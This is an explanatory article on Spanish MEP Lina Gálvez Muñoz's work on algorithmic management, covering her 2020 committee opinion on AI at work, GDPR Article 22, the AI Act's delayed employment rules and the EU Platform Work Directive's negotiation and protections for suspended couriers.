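# Lina Gálvez Muñoz on algorithmic management and AI at work

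## Who Lina Gálvez is and what algorithmic management means

Lina Gálvez Muñoz, born in Seville in 1969, is a Spanish economic historian who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She belongs to the Socialists and Democrats, the centre-left group. Her parliamentary work has mostly concerned industry, research and gender equality, but she has also done some work on employment, which led her to algorithmic management. Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline people at work. In 2020 she steered a committee opinion on AI in the workplace. The EU has since passed a directive on platform work, and her group wants another that would cover all workers.

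### Career and current posts

Gálvez studied the history of factories before she turned to algorithmic management. In her doctorate, finished at the European University Institute in Florence in 1998, she examined gender in the industrialisation of Seville's tobacco factory between 1887 and 1945. In 1999 she won the Ramón Carande prize for economic history for a related article on gender and technological change under the private managers of Spain's tobacco monopoly. She taught at Reading, Seville and Carlos III in Madrid before settling at Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, where she was vice-rector from 2007 to 2012. In 2018 and 2019 she was Andalusia's regional minister for knowledge, research and universities.

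Committee seats largely determine which laws a member of the European Parliament can shape. *Lina Gálvez Muñoz*, the curriculum vitae on her website, lists her for 2019–2024 as vice-chair of the industry and research committee, a member of the women's rights committee, and a substitute on the Committee on Employment and Social Affairs (the Employment Committee). A substitute can speak and draft texts but votes only when a full member from the same political group is away.

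After the 2024 election, the women's rights committee elected her chair by acclamation in July, according to the European Parliament's *Lina Gálvez elected Chair of the Women’s Rights and Gender Equality Committee*. She still holds the post, and her two-and-a-half-year mandate runs to about January 2027. The S&D Group's *Lina Galvez* also lists her as a full member of the industry and research committee and a substitute on international trade. She is no longer listed as a member of the Employment Committee, so its work on algorithmic management this term has gone ahead without her as a member. The women's rights and employment committees do overlap, however. The European Parliament's *Lina Gálvez* lists her as shadow rapporteur, the member who follows a text on behalf of her group, for a joint report of February 2026 on the gender pay and pension gap.

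Outside Parliament, she has been vice-president since June 2023 of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a Brussels think tank close to Europe's socialist parties. She also chairs its scientific council. FEPS's *Lina Gálvez Muñoz* still lists her in both roles.

Her declared meetings give a rough idea of how much of her time the subject takes now. MP of the Week's *Lina Gálvez* (2026), a third-party copy of Parliament's records, covers 100 of them between July 2024 and May 2026, and no subject line mentions algorithmic management. The closest is a November 2025 meeting with the director of the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, which was partly about the gendered impact of automated decision-making. Later that month she discussed ethical implementation of the AI Act with a compliance expert. Most of the meetings were about research funding, industry and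 women's rights, which fits her committee seats. Subject lines are short, so they are weak evidence of what she cares about.

### Her 2018 argument about robots

Gálvez had written about automation before she entered Parliament. In June 2018 the Observatorio de Desigualdad de Andalucía (2018), a network of charities, unions and university researchers that studies inequality in the region, published a summary of her chapter on robotisation and employment "from an ecofeminist perspective". Ecofeminist economics starts from unpaid care and the natural environment, which market prices mostly leave out.

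Gálvez opens the chapter by arguing that robots are easy to blame, and that people who blame them may overlook the economic policies that had already widened inequality and pushed risk onto individuals. She also suspects that talk of an unprecedented revolution can serve to justify particular policies, and that the alarm is louder this time partly because automation threatens journalists and other people who shape opinion. But she accepts that the current wave differs from earlier ones in speed and breadth.

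She concludes from economic history that technological change spreads its gains and losses unevenly between regions, between sectors, and between capital and labour. Whether a firm automates depends on the price of labour as well as the machines available. Low wages might therefore slow automation in Andalusia, where clerical and restaurant jobs are both common and exposed to it. She expects care work to resist automation for longer, because it needs social skills and because the region has an ageing population and attracts retired people from the rest of Europe. She relies here on a familiar list of three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Language models have since made creative intelligence much less of a bottleneck.

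Her central claim is that technology does not determine whether workers benefit. She thinks most people will probably miss out on the gains if wages keep shrinking as a share of income and jobs keep getting more precarious, and she attributes this to the structures of power in society. She applies the same reasoning to women, whose concentration in jobs that need social skills could protect them, while men's lead in technical occupations could give men most of the benefit. She argues that which effect is stronger depends on whether governments build what she calls a care economy, one that counts unpaid care as work and spends public money on looking after people.

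It also explains her doubts about universal basic income, then a popular answer to the fear of mass unemployment. She writes that a basic income would let people survive and keep buying but would not change the distribution of power. It could also give governments an excuse to cut the public services that women and people with low incomes depend on most, and could discourage women from taking paid work.

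A second article by Gálvez, *Historical and gender perspectives in the debate on robotization in employment* (BBVA OpenMind, undated), discusses time-use surveys in which people increasingly report having less time, even though working hours have fallen over the long run. She attributes this partly to workers losing control over their hours. Schedules depend on the needs of companies and customers, and zero-hours contracts make it impossible to plan, which is hardest on workers who also care for someone at home.

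Neither the chapter summary nor the article discusses software that manages workers. Gálvez blames unpredictable hours on contracts and employers, and does not mention the programs that draw up the rosters. The connection with her later work is therefore an inference, but a small one, because someone who thinks power at work decides the effects of technology will want rules on what employers may do with it. The chapter is weak evidence for that view. Its summary gives no case in which workers with more power got a better result from the same machine, and the observatory's editors describe the whole report as a synthesis that generates no new knowledge.

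### What algorithmic management looks like

Most cases are routine. An employer with a thousand applications for one job uses a program to extract qualifications and previous jobs from each CV, score them against the job description and rank the candidates. A recruiter then reads only the top thirty. In a supermarket chain, scheduling software combines sales forecasts with staff availability to produce next week's shifts. In a warehouse, the handheld scanner that shows a worker which item to fetch also logs the seconds between scans. Software turns the log into a productivity score and alerts a supervisor when the score drops below target. A delivery app may lock a courier's account after a run of bad ratings or a failed identity check, which immediately cuts off the courier's income.

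An automated monitoring system tracks or supervises people's work electronically, as the scanner does. An automated decision-making system makes or supports decisions that affect them, such as whom to hire or which account to lock. One product often does both, and neither requires AI. A fixed rule that suspends every courier below a certain rating is also algorithmic management, but some of the EU's protections cover only AI and so would not apply to it.

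Two safeguards with similar names recur in the debate. Human oversight means that people with the competence and authority to overrule a system supervise it on an ongoing basis. Human review is a worker's narrower right to have a person re-examine a particular automated decision. A company could offer every suspended courier a review and still have nobody checking whether the system suspends too many people.

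### The law before any special rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given workers some protection since May 2018, before the EU wrote rules for algorithmic management. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An employer may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because few employees can freely refuse their employer. Where the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.

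The word "solely" is the main limit on Article 22. The article covers a program that rejects job applicants with no person involved, an example given in the regulation's preamble. It probably does not cover the warehouse score if a supervisor considers the score and the circumstances before deciding on a warning. The answer changes if the supervisor just clicks "approve", because data protection authorities have long held that token involvement does not count. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took the same view of some of Uber's driver deactivations. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. That reasoning could also apply to CV rankings and productivity scores, though the case concerned a loan.

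Shift allocation is harder to classify, because one bad roster may not be "significant" enough, though a year of them surely is. Article 22 also applies to individuals, mostly after the fact, and does not oblige an employer to discuss a new system with the workforce before introducing it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies earlier, starting with the system itself. It entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI uses by risk. The text adopted that year classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for recruiting and selecting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitoring and evaluating performance. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers who use one must assign that oversight to competent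 people with the authority to act, and must tell workers and their representatives before introducing it. These duties do not apply to simple programs that only execute rules written by people, so they might not cover the courier's fixed rating threshold.

The rules for high-risk uses of AI in employment do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament and the Council of national governments attribute the delay to late technical standards, late national arrangements for checking compliance, and a heavier burden on companies than expected. They also softened a duty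 that already applied. Companies that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Otherwise, current law falls well short of the principle stated in the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, that algorithmic management and AI must be transparent and subject to human oversight. The AI Act's oversight duty will not apply to systems used on office or warehouse employees for another year. The Platform Work Directive sets separate rules for people who work through apps.

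### Opinions, initiative reports and directives

Gálvez's record on this subject spans several kinds of parliamentary text, which differ greatly in force. The weakest is a committee opinion, in which one committee sends non-binding suggestions to the committee in charge of a file. That committee can adopt, rewrite or ignore them. An opinion creates no rights or duties for employers or workers.

A legislative initiative report goes further, because the whole Parliament adopts it and formally asks the Commission to propose a law. Parliament needs this route because, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. The Commission may refuse, but it has to give reasons. Even a report that passes by a large majority changes nothing at a workplace unless the Commission proposes a law and that law is adopted.

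A directive is a law that the Commission proposes and Parliament and the Council agree. Each member state must then achieve the result it requires through national legislation by a deadline. Until a country does so, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive against a private employer. A regulation such as the AI Act binds companies without national legislation, though lawmakers can still change when it starts to apply, as the postponement showed.

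The authorship of a committee's text is less clear than its legal force. The rapporteur drafts the text, negotiates its final wording, and has more influence over it than any other member. But other members amend the draft and vote on it, so the final text belongs to the committee and may include passages the rapporteur opposed. Gálvez had that role in the Employment Committee in 2020.

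## Her 2020 opinion on AI in the workplace

On 7 September 2020 the Employment Committee adopted an opinion on AI with Gálvez as rapporteur. The Legal Affairs Committee was preparing a legislative initiative report on the ethics of AI in general, and the Employment Committee wanted that report to deal with work. The European Parliament (2020) published the opinion as an annex to the Legal Affairs report. The opinion has 12 recitals, which give the background, and 22 paragraphs of suggestions.

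The committee gave most of its reasons for acting in the recitals. It said that companies and workers often do not know which AI applications they are dealing with or what data those applications use. It also said that employers can use AI to monitor and predict performance, which affects people's careers, and that some applications already broke data protection law. The committee repeated a popular estimate that 65% of today's children will work in completely new types of job, but no known study is the source of that figure.

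### What the committee asked for

In paragraph 2, the committee called for a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone develops or deploys an AI system. The assessment would cover fundamental rights and working conditions, including health and safety. The committee was worried about burnout, "techno stress" and fatigue, which an ordinary data protection check could easily miss. It did not say who should carry out the assessment, which is a serious gap because an employer that has already chosen a product has little reason to find fault with it.

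In paragraph 1 the committee asked employers to inform and consult workers and their representatives from the start of the decision-making process. Once a company has signed a contract for a system and reorganised its shifts around it, a union can probably bargain only over details. The European Trade Union Confederation made a similar case that summer in its *Resolution on the European strategies on artificial intelligence and data*, urging the Commission not to compromise on involving unions in the design of AI tools.

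Paragraph 11 would keep humans in control of a system once it is running. AI decision-making would have to be accountable and contestable, "and where relevant reversible", meaning that somebody must answer for a decision, the worker must be able to challenge it, and the employer should undo it where that makes sense. Reversing a decision is easy when a holiday request has been refused but harder when a job has gone to someone else. European employers' organisations and unions had already accepted the general principle in their June 2020 agreement on digitalisation, which included a chapter on keeping humans in control.

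The committee also wanted regulators to have access to training data, statistical models and evidence that a system's results are valid (paragraph 4). Bias may show up only across thousands of decisions, so a worker who sees just one may not be able to detect it. An inspector with the data could check whether a hiring score predicts performance, or whether equally qualified women score lower. Training data has become harder to access since 2020, because many hiring products now run on general language models that neither the employer nor the vendor trained. Inspectors can still test results, for example by submitting the same CV under different names.

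The committee raised gender bias twice, listing it among the risks of AI in recruitment in paragraph 3 and warning in paragraph 19 against turning "analogue biases and prejudices into digital ones". Software that learns from past hiring decisions can pick up the recruiters' preferences. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not solve this, because career breaks and part-time work carry much of the same information. The committee also accepted that AI could help personnel departments prevent human bias.

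In paragraph 9, the committee wanted productivity gains from AI to reach the workforce, through wages among other things, and society at large, especially where the gains lead to job losses. This demand is the closest to Gálvez's 2018 chapter, in which she argued that who benefits from technology depends on power, but it is also the vaguest. The committee asked member states to study the effects of AI and to plan for reforms of taxes and contributions in case public revenue falls, but it proposed no way of moving profits into pay. The EU could not easily have done so anyway, because the treaties exclude pay from its main powers over working conditions.

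### One rejected applicant

Under paragraph 8, the most concrete part of the opinion, applicants and workers should receive written notice when an employer uses AI in recruitment or other personnel decisions, and be told how to request a human review that could reverse an automated decision.

Suppose an accountant is one of a thousand applicants for a job. She spent three years caring for her father, and the software treats the gap as a lack of recent experience and ranks her 212th. The recruiter reads only the top thirty CVs. Paragraph 8 would require the company to tell her that it used AI and how to ask for a review. That alone would help, since she might otherwise never learn that software had been used to screen her CV. If she asked, a person would review her application and could put her back among the candidates.

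The committee did not say when the notice is due, so it could arrive with the rejection, when the job may already be gone. Paragraph 8 gives her no right to the reasons for her ranking, so she may not know to contest the care break. The employer could also argue that the recruiter made the decision, so there is no automated decision to review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has the same weakness, though her right to notice would apply even if that argument succeeded.

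Even a successful review helps only one person, and other applicants with care breaks stay near the bottom unless they complain too. They have to be found through the risk assessment or by the regulator, which makes paragraphs 2 and 4 more important to the accountant than they seem.

### Her draft and the compromise

Gálvez's draft had three recitals and six paragraphs. Members tabled well over a hundred amendments to it, dated 24 June 2020. Amendments in the European Parliament show the original wording next to each change, so the draft can be reconstructed from them. The draft reflects her own position better than the adopted text, which differs from it in important ways.

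| Subject | Gálvez's draft | Text the committee adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting workers | Before AI goes into use | From the start of the decision-making process |
| AI decisions | Must be reversible | Must be accountable, contestable and "where relevant" reversible |
| Legislation | A framework for AI in the workplace | A proportionate framework for AI in general, with a special focus on work |
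| Productivity gains | Should also benefit society at large | Should also benefit companies, the workforce and society |
| Recruitment | No specific right | Written notice and a way to request human review |
| Workers' data | No provision | Workers own their data, even after leaving the job |
| Regulators | No provision | Access to training data, models and evidence of validity |

Human review, data ownership and regulators' access were therefore additions. All three appear in *22 Amendments of Estrella DURÁ FERRANDIS related to 2020/2012(INL)* on Parltrack, an independent website that copies parliamentary records. The committee adopted Durá Ferrandis's wording on regulators' access and "analogue biases" unchanged. There is no known record of Gálvez signing these amendments, but she may well have supported them, since Durá Ferrandis was a colleague in her Socialist group and Gálvez defended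 data ownership in plenary that October. The Green negotiator also proposed human review in nearly identical words, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Petra DE SUTTER related to 2020/2012(INL)*.

Eugenia Rodríguez Palop, who negotiated for the Left group, wrote almost all of paragraph 2, including the risk assessment, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Eugenia RODRÍGUEZ PALOP related to 2020/2012(INL)*. She also proposed a joint body of workers and employers in each company to monitor AI, but the committee only asked the two sides to monitor it together. It left out her EU job guarantee, her proposal to share gains through shorter hours, and her whistleblowing and appeal procedures, which included protection from retaliation. Without those procedures, paragraph 8 is weaker for existing employees, who have more to fear from challenging their employer than an outside applicant does.

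The liberal Renew group pushed in the other direction. One proposal in Parltrack's *26 Amendments of Samira RAFAELA related to 2020/2012(INL)* called for "adequate and sensible" human oversight, with accountability for decisions, in place of the rule that AI decisions must be reversible. The adopted wording seems to be a compromise between that proposal and a Socialist amendment requiring decisions to be contestable and reversible. Rafaela also wanted any general AI framework to address work, instead of the workplace framework in Gálvez's draft, and the committee largely accepted this.

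The committee made a similar concession in the recitals. In amendment 36, Durá Ferrandis noted that the EU had no common provisions on AI at work, which could distort competition, and concluded that "unified rules are necessary". The committee kept the description of the problem almost word for word but replaced the conclusion with a milder statement that AI should have "an appropriate regulatory framework".

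The centre-right negotiator, Ádám Kósa, wanted the text to recognise that AI can prevent human bias in recruitment. Parltrack's *Activities of Ádám KÓSA related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows that he also asked for clear liability rules and attention to platform workers. All of these points reached the final text in some form. Margarita de la Pisa Carrión, of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, proposed removing the references to surveillance, gender-biased algorithms and shareholders, according to Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Margarita DE LA PISA CARRIÓN related to 2020/2012(INL)*, but all three stayed in.

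Overall, the negotiations gave workers more specific rights on paper and weakened the call for a law that would enforce them.

### What owning data would mean

The committee stated in paragraph 16 that "workers are the owners of their data", even after the employment relationship ends. As a description of the law, this is wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people see and correct data about themselves, and in some circumstances delete it or take it elsewhere. It does not make the data their property, and an employer with a valid legal ground can keep using it.

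Giving workers ordinary ownership of their data would be awkward. An owner can usually stop others from using a thing, but employers have to keep payroll records and, under a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, a record of daily working hours. Much workplace data also concerns more than one party. A customer's complaint about a courier involves both of them, and a warehouse scan records the company's stock as well as the worker's speed.

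If workers literally owned their data, they could also sell it, which might leave them with less protection than they already have. Employers could write a transfer of ownership into every employment contract, and most applicants would probably sign, for the same reason that consent is unreliable at work. Data protection rights are harder to give away.

Control is a more workable idea, and it had wide support in the committee. Kósa's amendment referred to employees' right to control their own data, and Rodríguez Palop wanted that control to continue after the contract ends. A courier who changes apps, for instance, would benefit from taking along a record of completed deliveries. Data protection authorities interpret the existing right to move data as covering activity logs but not the scores a company derives from them. A former warehouse worker could therefore perhaps take the scan times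 but not the productivity score.

The concern behind the demand is reasonable. Mercader Uguina (2026), in *Refundar lo tuitivo*, argues that the imbalance of power at work comes increasingly from control of data and algorithms, and no longer only from ownership of the means of production. Individual property rights would do little to correct this imbalance, since one worker's data is worth almost nothing alone. The committee's other suggestion in paragraph 16, to examine whether workplaces need their own data protection rules, suits this problem better.

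### Whether a human reviewer corrects the software

Paragraph 8 depends on a person noticing what the software got wrong. Experiments on hiring give reasons to doubt that this happens reliably.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one the researchers had programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews, professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

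Kyra Wilson and colleagues found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. People working without AI, or with an AI that favoured no racial group, chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people using it did too, up to 90% of the time. Even those who thought poorly of the AI's advice were sometimes influenced by it.

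Neither experiment directly tests paragraph 8. Participants saw the AI's advice while deciding, whereas the accountant's reviewer would look at the decision after a complaint and could read her explanation of the gap. That might make the reviewer more alert. But a real reviewer also has reasons to leave the decision alone, because reversing it takes time and may embarrass a colleague. Review would most likely catch obvious mistakes in individual files but miss a consistent bias that looks reasonable in each one.

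Employers could make reviews more effective by choosing a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and hiding the software's score until the reviewer has formed a view. They could also publish how often reviews change the outcome. If thousands of requests produce no reversals, the reviewers are probably just approving the software's decisions. The committee did not ask for any of these measures. The better results with a fair system also suggest that testing software before use reduces bias more than reviewing its decisions afterwards.

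Automated supervision is a newer problem. According to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026), Lorenzo Cotino, the head of Spain's data protection agency, warned in May 2026 that AI requires more human control while companies are already automating supervision. An employer could use one AI system to reject the accountant and another to draft the answer to her complaint, leaving a person to sign it.

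### The votes and Parliament's resolution

The committee adopted the opinion by 46 votes to 6, with one abstention. Gálvez voted in favour as a substitute. All six votes against came from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, and the abstention from Renew. Supporters ranged from the Left to Beata Szydło, a former Polish prime minister from the European Conservatives and Reformists. De la Pisa Carrión also voted in favour. Broad agreement was easier to reach because the opinion was not binding and set no deadlines or penalties.

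On 20 October 2020 the full Parliament adopted the Legal Affairs report by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions. Its rapporteur was Ibán García del Blanco, another Spanish Socialist. Parliament asked the Commission for a law on AI in general and attached a draft regulation.

The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), an official summary, includes some of the Employment Committee's demands: human control, safeguards against bias, gender equality and a right to redress. Parliament went further than the committee on risk assessment by proposing that an independent national body assess and certify the technology, though this would be mandatory only for high-risk uses. Marcos Ros Sempere listed employment and recruitment among those uses when he presented the report in plenary.

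The summary's list of principles omits data ownership, the sharing of productivity gains and the duty to consult workers from the start. It includes redress only as a general right and does not mention written notice to job applicants. A short summary of a long resolution is weak evidence on these details, but it does indicate that Parliament did not treat them as central.

It is hard to know how much of the overlap is due to Gálvez's committee. Six other committees also sent opinions, and the Commission's white paper of February 2020 had already proposed treating AI in recruitment as high-risk. The Employment Committee was probably reinforcing ideas that already had plenty of support.

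Gálvez stated her own view most clearly in her speech in the debate the day before the vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine* (2020), the Estonian-language page of the record. Speaking in Spanish, she argued that greater efficiency must not mean more sophisticated ways of exploiting or supervising workers. She wanted the law to protect people from monitoring and metrics that damage their privacy, reputation, promotion prospects or job security. She said workers' data should belong to them even after they leave, but did not explain what that would involve. She added class and sexual orientation to the biases the committee had named. She did not mention human review or productivity gains.

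She ended her plenary speech by calling the initiative only a first step and saying that specific legislation on labour matters had to follow. She was repeating a request from her draft, which had asked for a framework for AI in the workplace. The committee had changed that request, making the framework one part of a general AI law.

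## The Platform Work Directive and her part in it

The Platform Work Directive covers only people who work through apps and online platforms. *Directiva de la Unión relativa al trabajo en plataformas digitales* (Pape, 2024), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes it as the first set of EU rules on algorithmic management and the product of difficult negotiations. The directive partly met the request Gálvez had made in plenary in 2020 for specific legislation on labour matters. Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian member of Gálvez's group, led the work on it as rapporteur, and there is little evidence of what Gálvez herself contributed.

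### What Gálvez did

In September 2021, before the Commission had proposed anything, Parliament adopted a resolution on platform workers by 524 votes to 39, with 124 abstentions. The rapporteur was Sylvie Brunet, a French liberal. Parliament asked for a rebuttable presumption of employment, under which a platform worker counts as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. It also wanted platforms to explain how they assign tasks, rate people, set prices and deactivate accounts.

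According to Parltrack's summary of the resolution, algorithmic decisions should be "accountable, contestable and, where appropriate, reversible". The Employment Committee used almost the same words in its 2020 opinion, for which Gálvez was rapporteur. The committee prepared both texts, so it probably reused its own wording, but nothing shows that Gálvez was responsible.

Parltrack lists her among the members active on the resolution and credits her with 42 amendments to it and 34 to the directive. These counts are weak evidence of how many she wrote, because Socialist members often tabled amendments together. The same rewording of one recital of the directive appears in Parltrack's *36 Amendments of Vilija BLINKEVIČIŪTĖ related to 2021/0414(COD)* and in its list for another Socialist, Evelyn Regner. Neither list names co-signatories. The amendments are good evidence of what Socialists on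 the committee wanted, but not of what Gálvez wrote or signed.

Gálvez has no known speech, article or explanation of vote on the directive, and Parltrack's breakdown of the plenary votes does not identify hers. Her colleague Estrella Durá Ferrandis spoke in a plenary debate on platform work and, according to estrelladura.eu, defended human control of algorithms and the regulation of AI at work. Employment was not Gálvez's main committee, so the lack of a statement does not mean she was indifferent, but her views on the two main disputes over the directive can only be inferred.

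### Employee or self-employed

When the Commission proposed the directive in December 2021, more than 28 million people in the EU worked through platforms, and about nine in ten platforms classified their workers as self-employed. Most of these people were genuinely self-employed, according to the proposal's summary in Parltrack's *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms*. But the Commission expected action against misclassification to reclassify between 1.72 million and 4.1 million people as employees, with rights such as the minimum wage and paid leave.

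A courier who believes she is really an employee can already go to court in most countries, but it is hard for her to prove because the company holds the data on how it ranks her and what happens when she refuses a job. A presumption of employment shifts the burden of proof to the company. The dispute was about what should trigger the presumption.

The Commission proposed five criteria, including whether the platform sets pay and whether it supervises the work electronically. A platform that met two would be presumed to be an employer. Gualmini dropped this test. She argued that platform work was too varied to fit five criteria, in remarks quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Parliament rapporteur Gualmini pushes for more robust employment protection in forthcoming*. A fixed threshold would also have given companies a reason to rewrite their terms until they met only one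 criterion.

The amendments listed under Blinkevičiūtė would have presumed that everyone working through a platform was an employee. If the company objected, authorities would have had an open-ended list of signs of control to consider, including an internal ranking that decides who gets work. The Employment Committee adopted the general presumption in December 2022. It also wanted inspectors to check a platform's other workers within a month of any one worker's reclassification.

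Some members thought this went too far. In May 2022, they feared that the directive would reclassify all platform workers as employees from the outset, according to Agence Europe's *Digital platforms, Elisabetta Gualmini’s report received with some reservations*. Platforms similarly argued that many couriers and drivers choose their own hours, turn down jobs and use several apps at once. A member of Parliament's transport committee had already proposed saying in the 2021 resolution that platforms let more people work part-time "on their own terms". Another member appealed to freedom of choice and free market initiative in an amendment to the directive, according to Parltrack's records.

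Governments also objected on legal grounds that a common test could upset arrangements national parliaments and courts had already made, since the EU has no single definition of an employee for all purposes. France, for example, had set up negotiations between platforms and elected representatives of self-employed drivers and couriers. Greece had its own statutory test for when a platform worker is independent.

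The flexibility argument is stronger for a student who delivers meals a few evenings a month than for a full-time courier who loses access to good shifts if she refuses orders. Employment law does not require fixed shifts, but a company that has to pay for idle time will probably want more control over when people work, so some workers would lose flexibility they value.

Spain's experience suggests that a presumption of employment can have uncertain effects and needs strong enforcement. Spain introduced one for delivery riders in 2021. Deliveroo left the country that year, citing its weak market position, while Glovo kept using self-employed riders and announced only in December 2024 that it would hire them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions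 and fines.

### Platforms only, or every employer

The other dispute was about whether the rules on algorithms should apply outside platforms. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green negotiator, proposed adding "and algorithmic management of work" to the directive's title, according to Parltrack's *131 Amendments of Kim VAN SPARRENTAK related to 2021/0414(COD)*.

Socialist amendments went in the same direction. One would have extended the right to an explanation to any worker, in any company, who was subject to an automated system. Another defined platforms to include any commercial service using algorithms to organise or supervise work "in any way", which, read literally, would have covered a supermarket chain with scheduling software.

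The case for a wider law was that a warehouse scanner can put as much pressure on a worker as a delivery app, and that it makes little sense for a courier to have stronger rights against software than the person who packed the parcel. A 2021 transport committee amendment had included the related point that bogus self-employment and zero-hours contracts also affect many workers outside the platform economy.

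But the Commission had designed its proposal around platforms. A wider scope would have brought in millions of ordinary employers, many of them small, whose costs the Commission's assessment had not examined. It would also have increased opposition to a law that governments were already resisting. The Employment Committee kept to platforms, and the 186 amendments in the European Parliament's *Improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) still carry the narrower title. Gálvez's 2020 draft had called for a framework for AI in the workplace generally, so she may well have sympathised with the wider scope, but she is not on record as supporting it for this directive.

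### The breakdown of February 2024

In February 2023, Parliament voted by 376 to 212, with 15 abstentions, to open negotiations on the committee's text. The Council agreed its position that June, under which the presumption would apply only if a platform met three of seven criteria. In December, negotiators agreed on two of five criteria, but too few governments supported the deal and it collapsed within days.

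Belgium then took over the Council presidency and tried an approach without EU criteria. Under the text that negotiators agreed on 8 February 2024, each country would create its own presumption, triggered by facts that show "direction and control" under national law, collective agreements or practice, taking account of the EU Court of Justice's case law. On 16 February, France, Germany, Greece and Estonia withheld their support, and the deal failed again.

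Four countries were enough to block the directive because of the Council's voting rules. A law needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. At least four governments representing more than 35% can block it, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. These four represented just under 37%. Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, said on her way into one of the Council meetings on the directive that multinationals were blocking protection for workers, according to El Cronista's *Para Yolanda Díaz, el futuro de Europa se juega en el debate*. Blaming companies explains little about Germany, whose coalition was divided on the issue.

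On 11 March Greece and Estonia changed sides. France and Germany together represented only about 34% of the EU's population, so they could no longer block the text. Parliament approved it on 24 April by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions. When the Council formally adopted the directive on 14 October, no government voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal blog post by Thoughts of European.

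Gualmini had wanted to remove the criteria so that the presumption would cover everyone. Governments accepted their removal because it let them decide who was covered. The same app could count as an employer in one country and not in another. Countries may also leave the presumption out of tax, criminal and social security proceedings. The Socialists did secure a reversed burden of proof in every country and detailed rules on algorithms.

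### What happens to a suspended courier

In the directive's preamble, published by the Council of the EU, lawmakers attribute the rise of platforms to algorithm-based technologies, including automated monitoring and decision-making systems. Articles 7 to 15 regulate these systems, and most of these rules apply whether or not the worker is an employee.

Suppose a self-employed courier works in a country that has copied the directive's minimum standards into law. After a haircut, she fails her app's face check and finds her account locked.

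The platform should have warned the worker that this could happen. By her first working day, it had to give her a written explanation, in plain language, of what it monitors, which kinds of decision its software takes or supports, which factors matter most in those decisions, and the grounds for suspending an account. It must also update her before making changes that affect her working conditions, and provide the information again whenever she asks.

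The face check itself may be lawful, because platforms may compare a courier's face with her own earlier photograph if data protection law otherwise allows it. They may not use automated systems to identify someone by searching a database of many people's faces. Other uses of data are banned even if the courier consents. The platform may not process data about her emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work. It may not predict whether she will join a union or strike, or infer such things as her ethnic origin, migration status or health. These bans also apply during recruitment.

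Locking the account is a bigger problem for the company, because Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This is stricter than the General Data Protection Regulation, which permits some fully automated decisions. The directive has no exception for immediately blocking an account that may have been stolen, so courts may have to decide whether a short block pending a human check counts as a restriction. They will also have to decide whether a token click counts as a human decision.

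Companies that automate these decisions can face large fines under existing law. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, even though the Netherlands had not yet transposed the directive.

If a person decided to suspend the courier, Article 11 entitles her to written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the training and authority to deal with them. She can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. The Employment Committee's 2020 opinion set no such deadline for job applicants.

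If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and at most two weeks after the decision. If it cannot, it must offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, by changing the software or abandoning it if necessary. The deadline for correction can pass before the platform has to answer her request for a review. If she asks on day ten, the reply could arrive on day 24, ten days after any correction was due. The directive also gives her no right to keep working while she waits, and two weeks without income could make a full-time courier miss her rent.

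Wrongful suspensions do not seem rare. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The workers reported this themselves and work under different laws, so the proportions may not hold in Europe.

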